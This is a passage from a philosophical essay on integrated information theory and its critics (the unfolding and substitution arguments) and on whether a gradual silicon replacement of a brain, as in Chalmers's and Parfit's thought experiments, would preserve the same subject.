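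That conclusion is premature. A person with a headache has the headache as well as the judgement that they are in pain, while a zombie has only the judgement. The person still has the headache even if zombies who make the same judgement are possible. Even Joe is right that he feels something, though he is wrong about almost everything he feels.

The paradox is a bigger problem for IIT's other starting points. Tononi and Boly also rely on introspection when they say that every experience is unified, has definite borders and has a structure. These are claims about what experience is like, which is what Joe gets wrong about his own. Someone can be certain that they have an experience and still be wrong about its structure.

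Moon and Pae recommend adding to IIT a requirement that a conscious state be one its subject could become aware of. This would exclude the most extreme kinds of unnoticed experience, but it would make IIT a different theory, because having the right cause-effect structure would no longer be enough for experience. The added requirement would depend partly on what a system can do.

### The unfolding argument

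Replacing Tononi's brain with a simulation keeps his reports the same and changes the structure that produces them. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use substitutions like this to argue that IIT is either false or unscientific. Their target is any *causal structure theory*, meaning a theory on which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. They include Lamme's theory, which links experience to feedback in the visual system. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

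1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume from the outset that certain internal workings indicate consciousness, because they are trying to find out which ones do.
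5. So causal structure theories are false if unfolded systems can be conscious, and outside science if their defenders insist that unfolded systems are not.

"Unfolding" a network means replacing it with a feed-forward one that has the same outputs, like the row of relays that reproduced the lamp's flashes. Doerig and colleagues give the example of a half-replaced patient much like Joe. Surgeons replace the part of the brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that receives and sends the same signals. The patient still says that they enjoy the sound of the rain, and gets the same results in every hearing test. Either the patient still has auditory experience, in which case it doesn't need feedback, or the experience has changed in a way that no experiment can reveal.

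The same method can add experience where there seems to be no need for it. Take a feed-forward network that computes a function F in two stages, *a* and then *b*. Between them, insert a device with high Φ that transforms the signals by some reversible function *g*, and then a feed-forward circuit that undoes *g*:

b(g⁻¹(g(a(x)))) = b(a(x)) = F(x)

The output is the same as before, but the network now contains a complex. Doerig and colleagues argue that the complex could have almost any experience, so according to IIT, a network that reports seeing a cat might be smelling ham.

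Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, remove a difference that might seem to matter, the extra parts in an unfolded network. They design two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. Each circuit has three on-off memory units, whose eight possible patterns keep count of the coins. The circuits match patterns to counts differently, so they need different wiring. One circuit, whose matching was chosen at random, has feedback among its units and a Φ above zero. In the other, influence between the units runs only one way, and Φ is zero.

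In ordinary binary counting, influence between digits runs only from right to left. The last digit changes with every coin, the middle digit changes if the last was 1, and the first digit changes if both of the others were 1. A driver couldn't tell which code the tollbooth was using, but according to IIT, only one of the two circuits could have any experience.

Doerig and colleagues object that nobody could find out whether the patient had any losses. Their objection doesn't rely on Chalmers's claim that a patient with unnoticed losses is implausible. An unfolded brain, like the row of relays, isn't a functional isomorph of the original, so someone could accept Chalmers's principle and still agree with IIT that the unfolded brain feels nothing.

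### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects most theories of consciousness, and not just IIT. They describe a test of such a theory as a comparison. The theory predicts an experience from data about a system's internal workings, such as a brain scan. The experimenter infers an experience from a report, such as the press of a button. The theory fails if the inferred experience isn't one that it predicted. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

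1. The theory is at least minimally informative, so for any internal data, there are other possible data from which it predicts an incompatible experience.
2. Internal data and reports are independent, so a system's internal workings can vary while its report stays the same.
3. For any report, therefore, two possible systems could give that report, although the theory predicts incompatible experiences for them.
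4. The experimenter infers the same experience from the same report in both cases.
5. So in at least one case, either the prediction or the inference is wrong.

This is true of every report an experiment could produce. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either all the experimenter's inferences are wrong or the theory is already false.

Denying that internal data and reports are independent leads to a different problem. If a theory's predictions depend entirely on what a system can report, no conceivable experiment could make them conflict with the reports, so experiments can't test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think this is arguably true of theories that identify experience with the information available for report.

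They explain why physicists don't face the same difficulty with temperature. A physicist can predict a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules, then check the prediction with a thermometer, whose reading depends on the temperature itself. On the standard assumption in consciousness research, a person's physical state determines both the brain scan and what the person reports, so experimenters have no separate way to measure experience.

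This objection doesn't favor functionalism over IIT, because a theory on which experience requires the brain's fine-grained organization also distinguishes between systems that give the same reports. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the argument to functionalist and computational theories by replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes, it no longer matches the reports, which stay the same. If the prediction never changes under such replacements, it doesn't depend on the details of the original program. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, had argued that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Organizational invariance on its own avoids the argument because it makes no prediction about systems organized differently from a brain,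 but for the same reason it isn't a full theory of consciousness.

### Starting from healthy people

Albantakis, who defends IIT, replied in 2020 and again in 2025 that the same report should not always carry the same weight. She argues that our first-hand knowledge of our own experience validates reports from healthy adult humans, but not those from a substituted system. She concludes that researchers should test a theory on healthy adults, in conditions that leave little doubt about what they are experiencing. If the theory explains their experience better than its rivals do, it can then be extended to infants, animals and machines.

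On this view, the unfolded brain isn't a counterexample to IIT. Its claim to be conscious conflicts with the theory only if the claim is good evidence, and nobody has shown that it is. The fourth premise of the unfolding argument is also less of an obstacle. Researchers can't start by assuming that a certain pattern of connections indicates experience, but they might come to rely on such a pattern after it had repeatedly matched people's reports. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and later used them to correct those feelings.

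Kleiner and Hoel anticipated the proposal to count only human reports. They object that it would make the behaviour of other animals worthless as evidence. If an octopus acted as though it was in pain and a theory predicted none, researchers would have to accept the theory's prediction. They also suspect that even in humans, the brain's internal workings can vary independently of reports, especially when researchers intervene with magnetic stimulation. Albantakis can still count animal behaviour as evidence, because evolution gives us a separate reason to think that animals resemble us, but the point about humans is harder for her to answer.

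Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) also replied, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, that nobody can measure pure first-person experience, only reports, brain activity and the relations between them. They add that if IIT is true, experience has no effect on reports, so we can't trust the reports about experience that the theory's axioms rely on. Defenders of IIT will reply that experience does have effects, since they identify it with a causal structure. But Herzog and colleagues are right that a science needs more than one person's certainty about their own experience.

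Joe creates a more specific problem for Albantakis. He begins as a healthy adult whose reports she would accept. As the surgeons move his neurons into the computer, he can still compare his headache with his description of it, and he always finds that they match. If first-hand validation is something the brain does, then Joe does it too and gets the wrong answer. Albantakis would have to say that validation works only in brains like ours. This position is consistent, and it resembles Block's claim that Joe's condition is one of those that make introspection unreliable. But no test that relies on the patient's reports could show where in the series validation stops working.

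### Neurons that never fire

IIT predicts that disabling a neuron that isn't firing can change what a person feels, so on this theory experience depends on more than neural activity, even in ordinary living brains. Albantakis reports that researchers are now testing this prediction.

It is hard to see how a person's report could isolate the effect of silent neurons on experience. Suppose someone is looking at a blank wall, and researchers briefly disable some silent neurons that, according to IIT, help make the wall look spread out. If every other neuron fires as before, the person will say what they would have said anyway, since speaking depends on neurons firing. If the person instead reports that part of the wall has vanished, some neurons must have fired differently, and a rival theorist can attribute the changed experience to that difference.

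A precise prediction would still be worth testing. If IIT correctly predicted which part of the wall would seem to shrink or disappear, and its rivals didn't, that would be some evidence for it. A report of no change would be harder to interpret, because a defender could say the person had failed to notice, so researchers would have to decide in advance how much unnoticed change to allow.

A thought experiment about replay shows that functionalists also have to separate experience from activity. Suppose scientists record when each of Dave's neurons fires during five minutes of the basketball game. The next day, they fit each neuron with a device that makes it fire at the recorded times, whatever signals reach it. The activity is the same as the day before, and Dave says the same things about the game and his headache. But his neurons no longer affect one another's firing, so he has lost his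 functional organization.

A functionalist who concludes that Dave now feels nothing has to accept that experience can disappear while every neuron fires just as it did before, which looks much like the result IIT's critics find absurd. But the functionalist can point out that the replayed brain has lost the ability to respond to changes around it. If someone turned off the lights in the arena, the replayed Dave would go on describing the players' shirts, while Twin Tononi would stop and ask what had happened. A defender of IIT has to say that Twin Tononi's experience is gone although he can still do everything he could before.

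In a harder version, Dave's neurons stay connected, and the device acts only if one of them departs from the recording. Conditions are identical to the day before, so none does, and the device stays idle. Its presence changes what would have happened if a neuron had misfired, but it seems odd that an idle device could take away Dave's headache.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin and answer that only components that help produce the system's present state count towards the relevant structure. Under this rule, the idle device doesn't count and Dave keeps his headache. But functionalists who adopt the rule can no longer say that every fact about what a system would do matters to its experience.

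### Experience at the level of the simulation

Kanai and Ma are developing a kind of functionalism that shares some of IIT's commitments. In an earlier paper, Ma and Kanai set out its basic idea, that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on a structure the system has regardless of how an observer labels its states. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock prices, so neither reading can explain why the system has an experience. The system's parts must also constrain one another in ways that intervening on them would reveal.

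An example from Kanai and Ma illustrates what the second condition excludes. Their system has two on-off parts, *x* and *y*, and an on-off input, *u*. At each step, *x* takes the previous value of *y*, and *y* comes on if exactly one of *x* and *u* was on. The output is *x*. One version of the system updates the same two registers at every step. An unfolded version has a new pair of components for each step, and a third version looks up the output in a table.

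All three can produce the same outputs, but they respond differently to interference. Holding *y* off in the first version keeps the output off from the next step until someone releases *y*. In the unfolded version, a different component plays the role of *y* at each step, so someone would have to hold off each one in turn to get the same result. The table needn't contain anything that corresponds to *y*. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the first version is sure to have the target's internal organization. A functionalist who agrees can join IIT's defenders in doubting that unfolded brains are conscious.

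They think this weakens the unfolding argument, but it answers only part of it. It shows that a functionalist can distinguish the three versions in a principled way, but it doesn't provide an experiment to confirm that the distinction matters to experience, because all three would still give the same reports. Doerig and colleagues could make the same complaint about this theory as about IIT.

Kanai and Ma don't assume IIT's exclusion rule, which limits a system's experience to a single scale, though they don't say the rule is wrong. Without it, a computer might have one structure at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the neurons it simulates. If the second were the kind of structure that matters, there would be an experience at that level, whatever was true of the transistors. Twin Tononi could then be right about himself, and moving Joe's neurons into the computer needn't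 make his headache fade.

Even without exclusion, IIT's own calculations would not give this result, since analysing the 117-unit computer by whole registers didn't recover its target's structure. Kanai and Ma also have to change what counts as a unit. They suggest that a unit could be a combination of physical elements, and that starting with the hardware parts already imposes an outsider's description. But they leave open which units and which scale are right, and don't claim that any existing computer meets their conditions.

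Their proposal could also lead to too many subjects. A brain has causal structure at the level of neurons and of larger groups of neurons. If more than one level supports an experience, Dave's head could contain several overlapping subjects, all sharing the same spoken report of a headache. One reason to want exclusion is that it prevents this.

Tononi and Boly also defend the rule on the grounds that experience seems to have definite borders. But Dave would say that his experience had definite borders whether there was one subject in his head or several, because the same neurons would produce the same words. Under IIT itself, what a person reports can differ from what they experience, so Dave's report is weak evidence for the rule.

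## Whether a gradual upload would be the same subject

If every premise of the fading qualia argument is true, Robot sees bright red jerseys and has a throbbing headache, just as Dave would. It doesn't follow that Robot is Dave, because organizational invariance concerns what kind of experience a system has, and two people can have the same kind.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses billiard balls to distinguish qualitative from numerical identity. Two white balls that are exactly alike are *qualitatively* identical, but they are still two balls. If he paints one of them red, it looks different but is *numerically* identical to the ball he started with, because it is the same ball. People who hope to live on as an upload want the upload to be numerically identical to them.

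Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, accepts that his principle can't show that an upload would be the same person. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, and so has the same organization and the same kind of conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Two systems can therefore share an organization without being the same person, so it takes a further argument to show that someone would survive uploading.

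In 1995, Chalmers worried that a switch controlling half of Dave's brain might create a new person. He didn't say why a switch controlling 20 or 25 per cent would be less likely to do so. If the worry is sound, surgeons who replaced too much of Dave's brain at once could preserve every feature of his experience and still end up with a different person.

### One per cent a month

In the gradual version, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with an equivalent silicon circuit every month for 100 months. Chalmers writes Daveₙ for the system after *n* months and argues as follows:

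1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, then Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The numbering has to start at zero, with Dave₀ as Dave before the first operation, because otherwise nothing connects Dave to the series. "Identical" means numerically identical throughout. The second premise then follows from the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.

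The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise. Chalmers finds it hard to see how changing 1 per cent of a system could change its identity. But 1 per cent of a human brain is about 860 million neurons, so someone could reasonably doubt this. Chalmers replies that we can make the steps smaller, down to single neurons or less. Anyone who still rejects the premise must hold that replacing one neuron can in effect kill a person. In that case, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us without our knowing it.

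The argument also assumes that the chips preserve consciousness. Chalmers defends this assumption separately, with a version of the fading qualia argument, so any weakness in that defense also weakens the case that the subject survives.

Chalmers adds that if gradual uploading ever happens, most people will come to see it as survival, because their uploaded friends will say that they are still there. This is a plausible prediction about public opinion, but what the friends say isn't evidence that they survived, since they would say the same thing if they hadn't. Chalmers's own conclusion is more cautious. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind, and "reasonably confident" that it is a form of survival.

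### Small steps that end with someone else

Chalmers denied that the fading qualia argument was a sorites, because his objection was to what the halfway patient would be like. He can't say the same of the argument that a gradual upload would be the same subject, since its first premise is appealing because each step is small. He acknowledges that an opponent could treat this argument as a slippery slope.

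One of Parfit's thought experiments shows how badly such reasoning can go wrong. He imagines a range of operations, the Combined Spectrum, in which surgeons replace some of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at 30. If they replace a few, the patient wakes with a few apparent memories of Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. If they replace nearly all, the patient is almost exactly like Garbo. At the far end of the spectrum, they destroy Parfit and build a perfect replica of Garbo out of new matter.

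The replica of Garbo plainly isn't Parfit, yet each operation differs only trivially from the next. So either one tiny extra replacement makes the difference between the patient being Parfit and being someone else, or in some middle cases there is no answer to whether the patient is Parfit. Parfit accepts the second option. He thinks that once we know which cells the surgeons will replace and how the patient's mind will change, "Will it be me?" is an *empty question*, because "yes" and "no" would not describe different outcomes.

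In *A Response* (1987), Parfit compares this with a club that stops meeting and restarts years later with the same name and rules, and perhaps some of the old members. Most people don't think there is a hidden fact about whether it is the same club. Thinking this way about oneself is much harder. If the patient will wake up in pain, it seems that either I will feel that pain or I won't, and Parfit agrees that we can't make sense of the pain being partly mine.

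In Garbo's case, unlike Dave's, Parfit's memories and character disappear along with his cells. A closer comparison to Dave's case is Parfit's Physical Spectrum, in which the new cells are exact duplicates of the old ones. Whether surgeons replaced 1 per cent, half or 99 per cent of his brain and body, the patient would be psychologically just like him. Parfit says most people find it least implausible that the patient is always him. On that view, psychological continuity is enough for survival, whatever happens to the brain.

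But the Physical Spectrum is a range of alternative single operations, whereas Dave has a hundred operations one after another. Parfit thinks this difference matters to physical continuity. He describes a wooden ship that contains none of its original wood after fifty years of repairs but is still the same ship. A brain could likewise have all its matter replaced bit by bit and keep working throughout. At the far end of the Physical Spectrum, though, the surgeons destroy the brain and only later make another. So someone could think that replacing everything at once kills the patient and still accept that Dave survives.

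But the ship stays wooden, while Dave's brain becomes silicon. Whether a thing can survive a change that large depends on what kind of thing it is. Parfit points out that a caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly, but a self-portrait doesn't survive if the artist gradually repaints it as a portrait of his father.

In *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Peter Unger (1990) describes his account of survival as psychologically aimed but physically based, and he thinks Parfit and others have "vastly" underrated physical continuity. On a view like this, even if Dave has the right memories and character at each stage, he survives only if the hybrid of neurons and chips is also physically continuous with his original brain, in whatever way survival requires.

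### From three years to one second

Chalmers next asks what would happen if the surgeons worked faster. He sees no difference in principle between taking years, hours or minutes. The table shows how long the whole replacement would take at different rates, with the number of neurons rounded up to 10¹¹. The last column gives the share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second, about how long Tononi and Koch think a moment of human consciousness lasts.

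| Neurons replaced per second | Time for whole brain | Share replaced in 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 0.0000001% |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 0.0001% |
| 1 billion | 100 seconds | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 10 seconds | 1% |
| 100 billion | 1 second | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 seconds | 100% |

If identity fails somewhere in this table, it is hard to say where. Chalmers suggests that at very high speeds, the surgeons would replace so much of the brain from one moment to the next that consciousness might not be continuous. His figures from 1995 give a rough threshold. If replacing half the brain within a single moment is too much, and a moment lasts a tenth of a second, continuity is in doubt when the whole procedure takes less than a fifth of a second. A one-second upload would replace only 10 per cent per moment, well within what he thought might be safe.

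I wouldn't put much trust in that number, because nobody knows how long a moment of experience lasts, or whether experience comes in moments at all, and Chalmers chose his percentages for a different purpose. But the calculation shows that if survival depends only on continuity between moments, a replacement that took a minute would be as good as one that took three years.

In the most extreme case, the surgeons replace everything at once. Chalmers argues that if Dave survives a procedure lasting seconds, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive an instant one. He thinks an opponent's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential because they pass identity from one system to the next, and an instant procedure has no such stages.

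Chalmers also gives an argument against survival. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while Dave's brain survives, destroying the brain seems unlikely to make him Dave. An optimist can reply that Dave divides and survives as both. Chalmers leans towards optimism about instant destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

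Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent the view that the traveller dies.

### Whether slow replacement is any better than a scan

The speed argument can also be used against favoring gradual uploading. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against people who think Dave would survive slow replacement but not a procedure that freezes, slices and scans his brain, then builds a new one from the data. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce silicon brains that are identical down to the last atom. They then connect the two procedures through instant replacement, in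 which billions of tiny devices learn what Dave's neurons do and all take over at the same moment when someone flips a master switch.

Wiley and Koene first compare instant replacement with the scan. The obvious difference is distance, since a scanned brain might end up across the room while the devices stay in Dave's head. They reply that each device sits 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces, so both procedures move the brain's functions through space. If identity depended on distance, there would have to be either an exact cut-off or a gradual blend of the old person with a new one. They find both absurd. A gradual blend would mean that a silicon brain could be 80 per cent Dave on one table and 30 per cent Dave on another, even though the two results were the same atom for atom.

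Then they use the range of speeds to compare instant replacement with slow replacement. Even a 100-day procedure would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Again there would have to be a cut-off or a blend, and the end product would be the same at every speed. They conclude that Dave survives both slow replacement and scanning, or neither. They think he survives both, but they don't claim that this argument proves he survives either.

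Wiley and Koene deny that this is another sorites argument. Everyone agrees at the start that a heap differs from a single grain. Whether slow replacement differs from scanning is the point in dispute, so there is no agreed difference for small steps to obscure. This is fair, but it only stops their opponents from assuming the difference. If someone has an independent reason to think the two procedures differ, the lack of an obvious cut-off counts against that difference no more than it counts against the difference between a heap and a grain.

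Wiley and Koene's argument about distance is also partly weak. They add up the tiny distances that the functions of billions of neurons move and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which they think makes a few metres across a room trivial. But if a billion ants each move a centimetre, the colony hasn't travelled 10,000 kilometres. Their conclusion that distance is irrelevant is still plausible, because carrying Dave across the room in a chair doesn't threaten his identity.

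They rely most on the final product being the same. Weber objects in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that what a thing is like now doesn't determine which earlier thing it was. A perfect duplicate of Dave that formed by chance on the other side of the galaxy wouldn't be Dave, because nothing that happened to Dave would have caused it to be as it is.

Weber thinks speed matters because it affects *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later states. If a mechanic replaces a few parts of your car each year, you still have the same car when the last original part is gone. If he throws away every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a new car. With gradual replacement, most of the parts that keep the car going at any time already belonged to it, including replacements that have been in place for a while.

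Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 of the 100 parts are old at any time once the process is under way. At five parts per unit, 85 are old, and at ten, 70. With instant replacement, none are. He concludes that a slowly replaced brain is one continuing brain that turns into silicon, while instant replacement and scanning each destroy one brain and start another.

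In this model, the share of parts that are new at any moment is the time one part takes to settle in, divided by the time the whole replacement takes. If a chip needed a day to become part of Dave's brain, the three-year procedure would keep the share of new parts below 0.1 per cent, but the 28-hour procedure would raise it to 86 per cent. If a chip needed only a tenth of a second, the share would be 10 per cent even in the one-second procedure. Weber gives no settling time for neurons. He requires only that the chips take an active part in the brain's work, and a chip might do that within milliseconds. His argument therefore distinguishes gradual from instant replacement but doesn't show how slow the surgeons would have to be.

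It also isn't clear that instant replacement lacks immanent causation. The devices are in the right states when the switch flips because they have been following Dave's neurons. Weber would presumably count this as one object affecting another, not as a brain sustaining itself. But that assumes the devices aren't yet part of the brain, and it is hard to see what settles this apart from our judgements about cars and trees. Chalmers warns that such questions about ships may be partly verbal, but whether Dave survives seems to be a deeper question.

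Weber accepts that there will be borderline cases between definite survival and definite death. He thinks they seem impossible only because we picture our own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience.

Chalmers's case is strongest for in-place replacement, where each chip joins a working brain. He also allows gradual uploading by simulation on a remote computer, which might have existed for years before it simulated its first neuron. It is hard to describe that computer as Dave's old brain with new parts, however slow the transfer.

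Wiley and Koene compare a person to a book, which is one work however many printed copies there are, so they don't need the computer to be Dave's brain. On this view, BioDave and DigiDave would be two instances of one person, even if one had a headache and the other didn't. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would require a mind to be an abstract object, like a book. He points out that there could then be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book, and that the leading theories of personal identity treat minds as concrete things.

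Parfit would say that both sides care too much about identity. He argues that the psychological connections between a person and a replica are what matter, so destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival. He adds that ordinary survival is therefore no better than destruction and replication. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns this into a problem for people who want to upload. It argues that they have reason to want survival only if identity is more than a pattern, but reason to think uploading provides it only if identity is just a pattern.

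### An unbroken stream

If experience persists through the replacement, Chalmers can appeal to more than the smallness of the steps. He supposes that Dave stays awake throughout and argues that:

1. Replacing a neuron or a small group of them doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If nothing interrupts it from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
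4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

This argument avoids the problem with Garbo better than the first did, because Chalmers adds that the continuity should come with other psychological continuity, such as continuity of memory. Dave would go from one sentence to the next and one twinge to the next, as he normally does.

The last step is the most questionable, because one subject could perhaps hand a stream of consciousness to another, just as relay runners pass along a baton without a break although no runner covers the whole distance. Nothing in the experience would reveal the handover, since each subject would begin with the memories and expectations of the one before. But the same could be happening to everyone all the time. Unless chips give some special reason to suspect a handover, Dave is no worse off than the rest of us. Chalmers claims only that Dave survives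 gradual uploading to the extent that people ordinarily survive over many years.

Wiley and Koene doubt that the stream helps distinguish slow uploading from fast. They say nobody has explained why a stream should survive one speed and not another when the resulting brain is the same, and they suggest that the stream might survive a scan or may not exist at all. However, a scan that freezes Dave's brain does stop his experience for a while, and slow replacement need not. Such an interruption can't always be fatal, because people survive dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia. An unbroken stream may therefore be good evidence of survival without being necessary for it.

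### A fading subject and a shrinking one

If chips can't support experience, Dave's stream of consciousness ends before the replacement is complete. Chalmers says that without consciousness he would arguably not exist at all, or would have at best "a sort of zombified existence". Robot would keep Dave's job, keep his promises and recognize his friends. A theory on which identity depends only on memory, character and plans, defined by what they do, might imply that Dave was still there, but he would not go on experiencing things, as he wanted to. Some biological theories of identity might also count him as surviving for as long as a silicon brain kept his body alive.

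It is also unclear when Dave would stop existing. Joe still feels something, and a person doesn't stop existing because a headache gets milder or colours look paler. If experience fades evenly, Dave might exist until the last trace of it is gone. He would then have died without anyone, including himself, noticing anything wrong.

The question is harder under integrated information theory when remote simulation shrinks the complex. The theory identifies an experience with a complex's structure, but that doesn't determine whether tomorrow's complex belongs to the same subject as today's. The structure changes even in ordinary life as neurons change state, so a different structure can't be enough to make a different subject.

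Dave seems to still be there after a moderate loss. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene note that doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived. If a person can survive with half a brain, a complex that has lost half its neurons could still be Dave's.

Near the end, this is much less convincing. Suppose only a small patch of visual cortex is left. It might have a faint experience of spread-out space, but no memories of Dave's life or thoughts about it. Parfit's version of the physical theory requires enough of the original brain to survive "to be the brain of a living person", and this patch is far too small. The computer, however, is producing Dave's jokes and recalling his childhood. In an ordinary person, the experience and the psychology belong together, so theories of identity based on either one usually give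 the same result. Here, the patch would have what is left of the experience and the computer would have the psychology, and neither would be a good candidate for Dave.

If the complex split in two instead of shrinking, the two halves would be equally good candidates for being Dave. They can't both be Dave if they aren't identical to each other. Parfit holds that in such cases the original person is identical to neither half but has the relation that matters in survival to each. This is easier to accept when both halves can speak for themselves, and Joe's couldn't.

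None of this arises if the surgeons use in-place chips that IIT counts as proper units. The complex would keep its structure as its parts were replaced, much like the ship.

### Going back to neurons

Suppose the replacement did end Dave's experience, and ten years later the surgeons reverse the replacement one chip at a time. Someone would then feel headaches again, but whether that person is Dave may depend on what happened to his neurons in the meantime.

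The surgeons might have kept the original neurons dormant, as in Shanahan's reversible procedure. Chalmers says that reactivating a frozen brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, and this seems right for Dave too. Parfit gives a similar example of a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. The owner gets the same watch back, whether it existed in pieces all along or went out of existence and came back.

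The case for Dave remaining the same subject is weaker if the surgeons destroyed his neurons and grew new ones from records. Weber argues that if one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled, putting all its original matter back in the right order would produce only a replica. If the upload destroyed Dave's brain, a brain built later from the computer's records would also be a replica, and its headaches would belong to a different subject.

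But Weber's reasoning gives a different result if the surgeons replaced the neurons with chips slowly and in place, and later replaced the chips with neurons the same way. Each chip, and later each new neuron, would have had time to become part of the brain. The same brain would exist throughout, losing the ability to support experience and later regaining it. This looks more like long anaesthesia than death, although an anaesthetized brain still has the neurons it needs to wake up. Weber's argument for survival requires the continuing brain to keep supporting a mental life, so a defender would have to decide whether Dave was absent or merely unconscious for those ten years.

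The patient couldn't settle the question, because Robot would have been storing memories for ten years and the new neurons would inherit them. Whoever woke up would remember being Dave the whole time, including years in which, on this hypothesis, nobody had the experiences they remembered.
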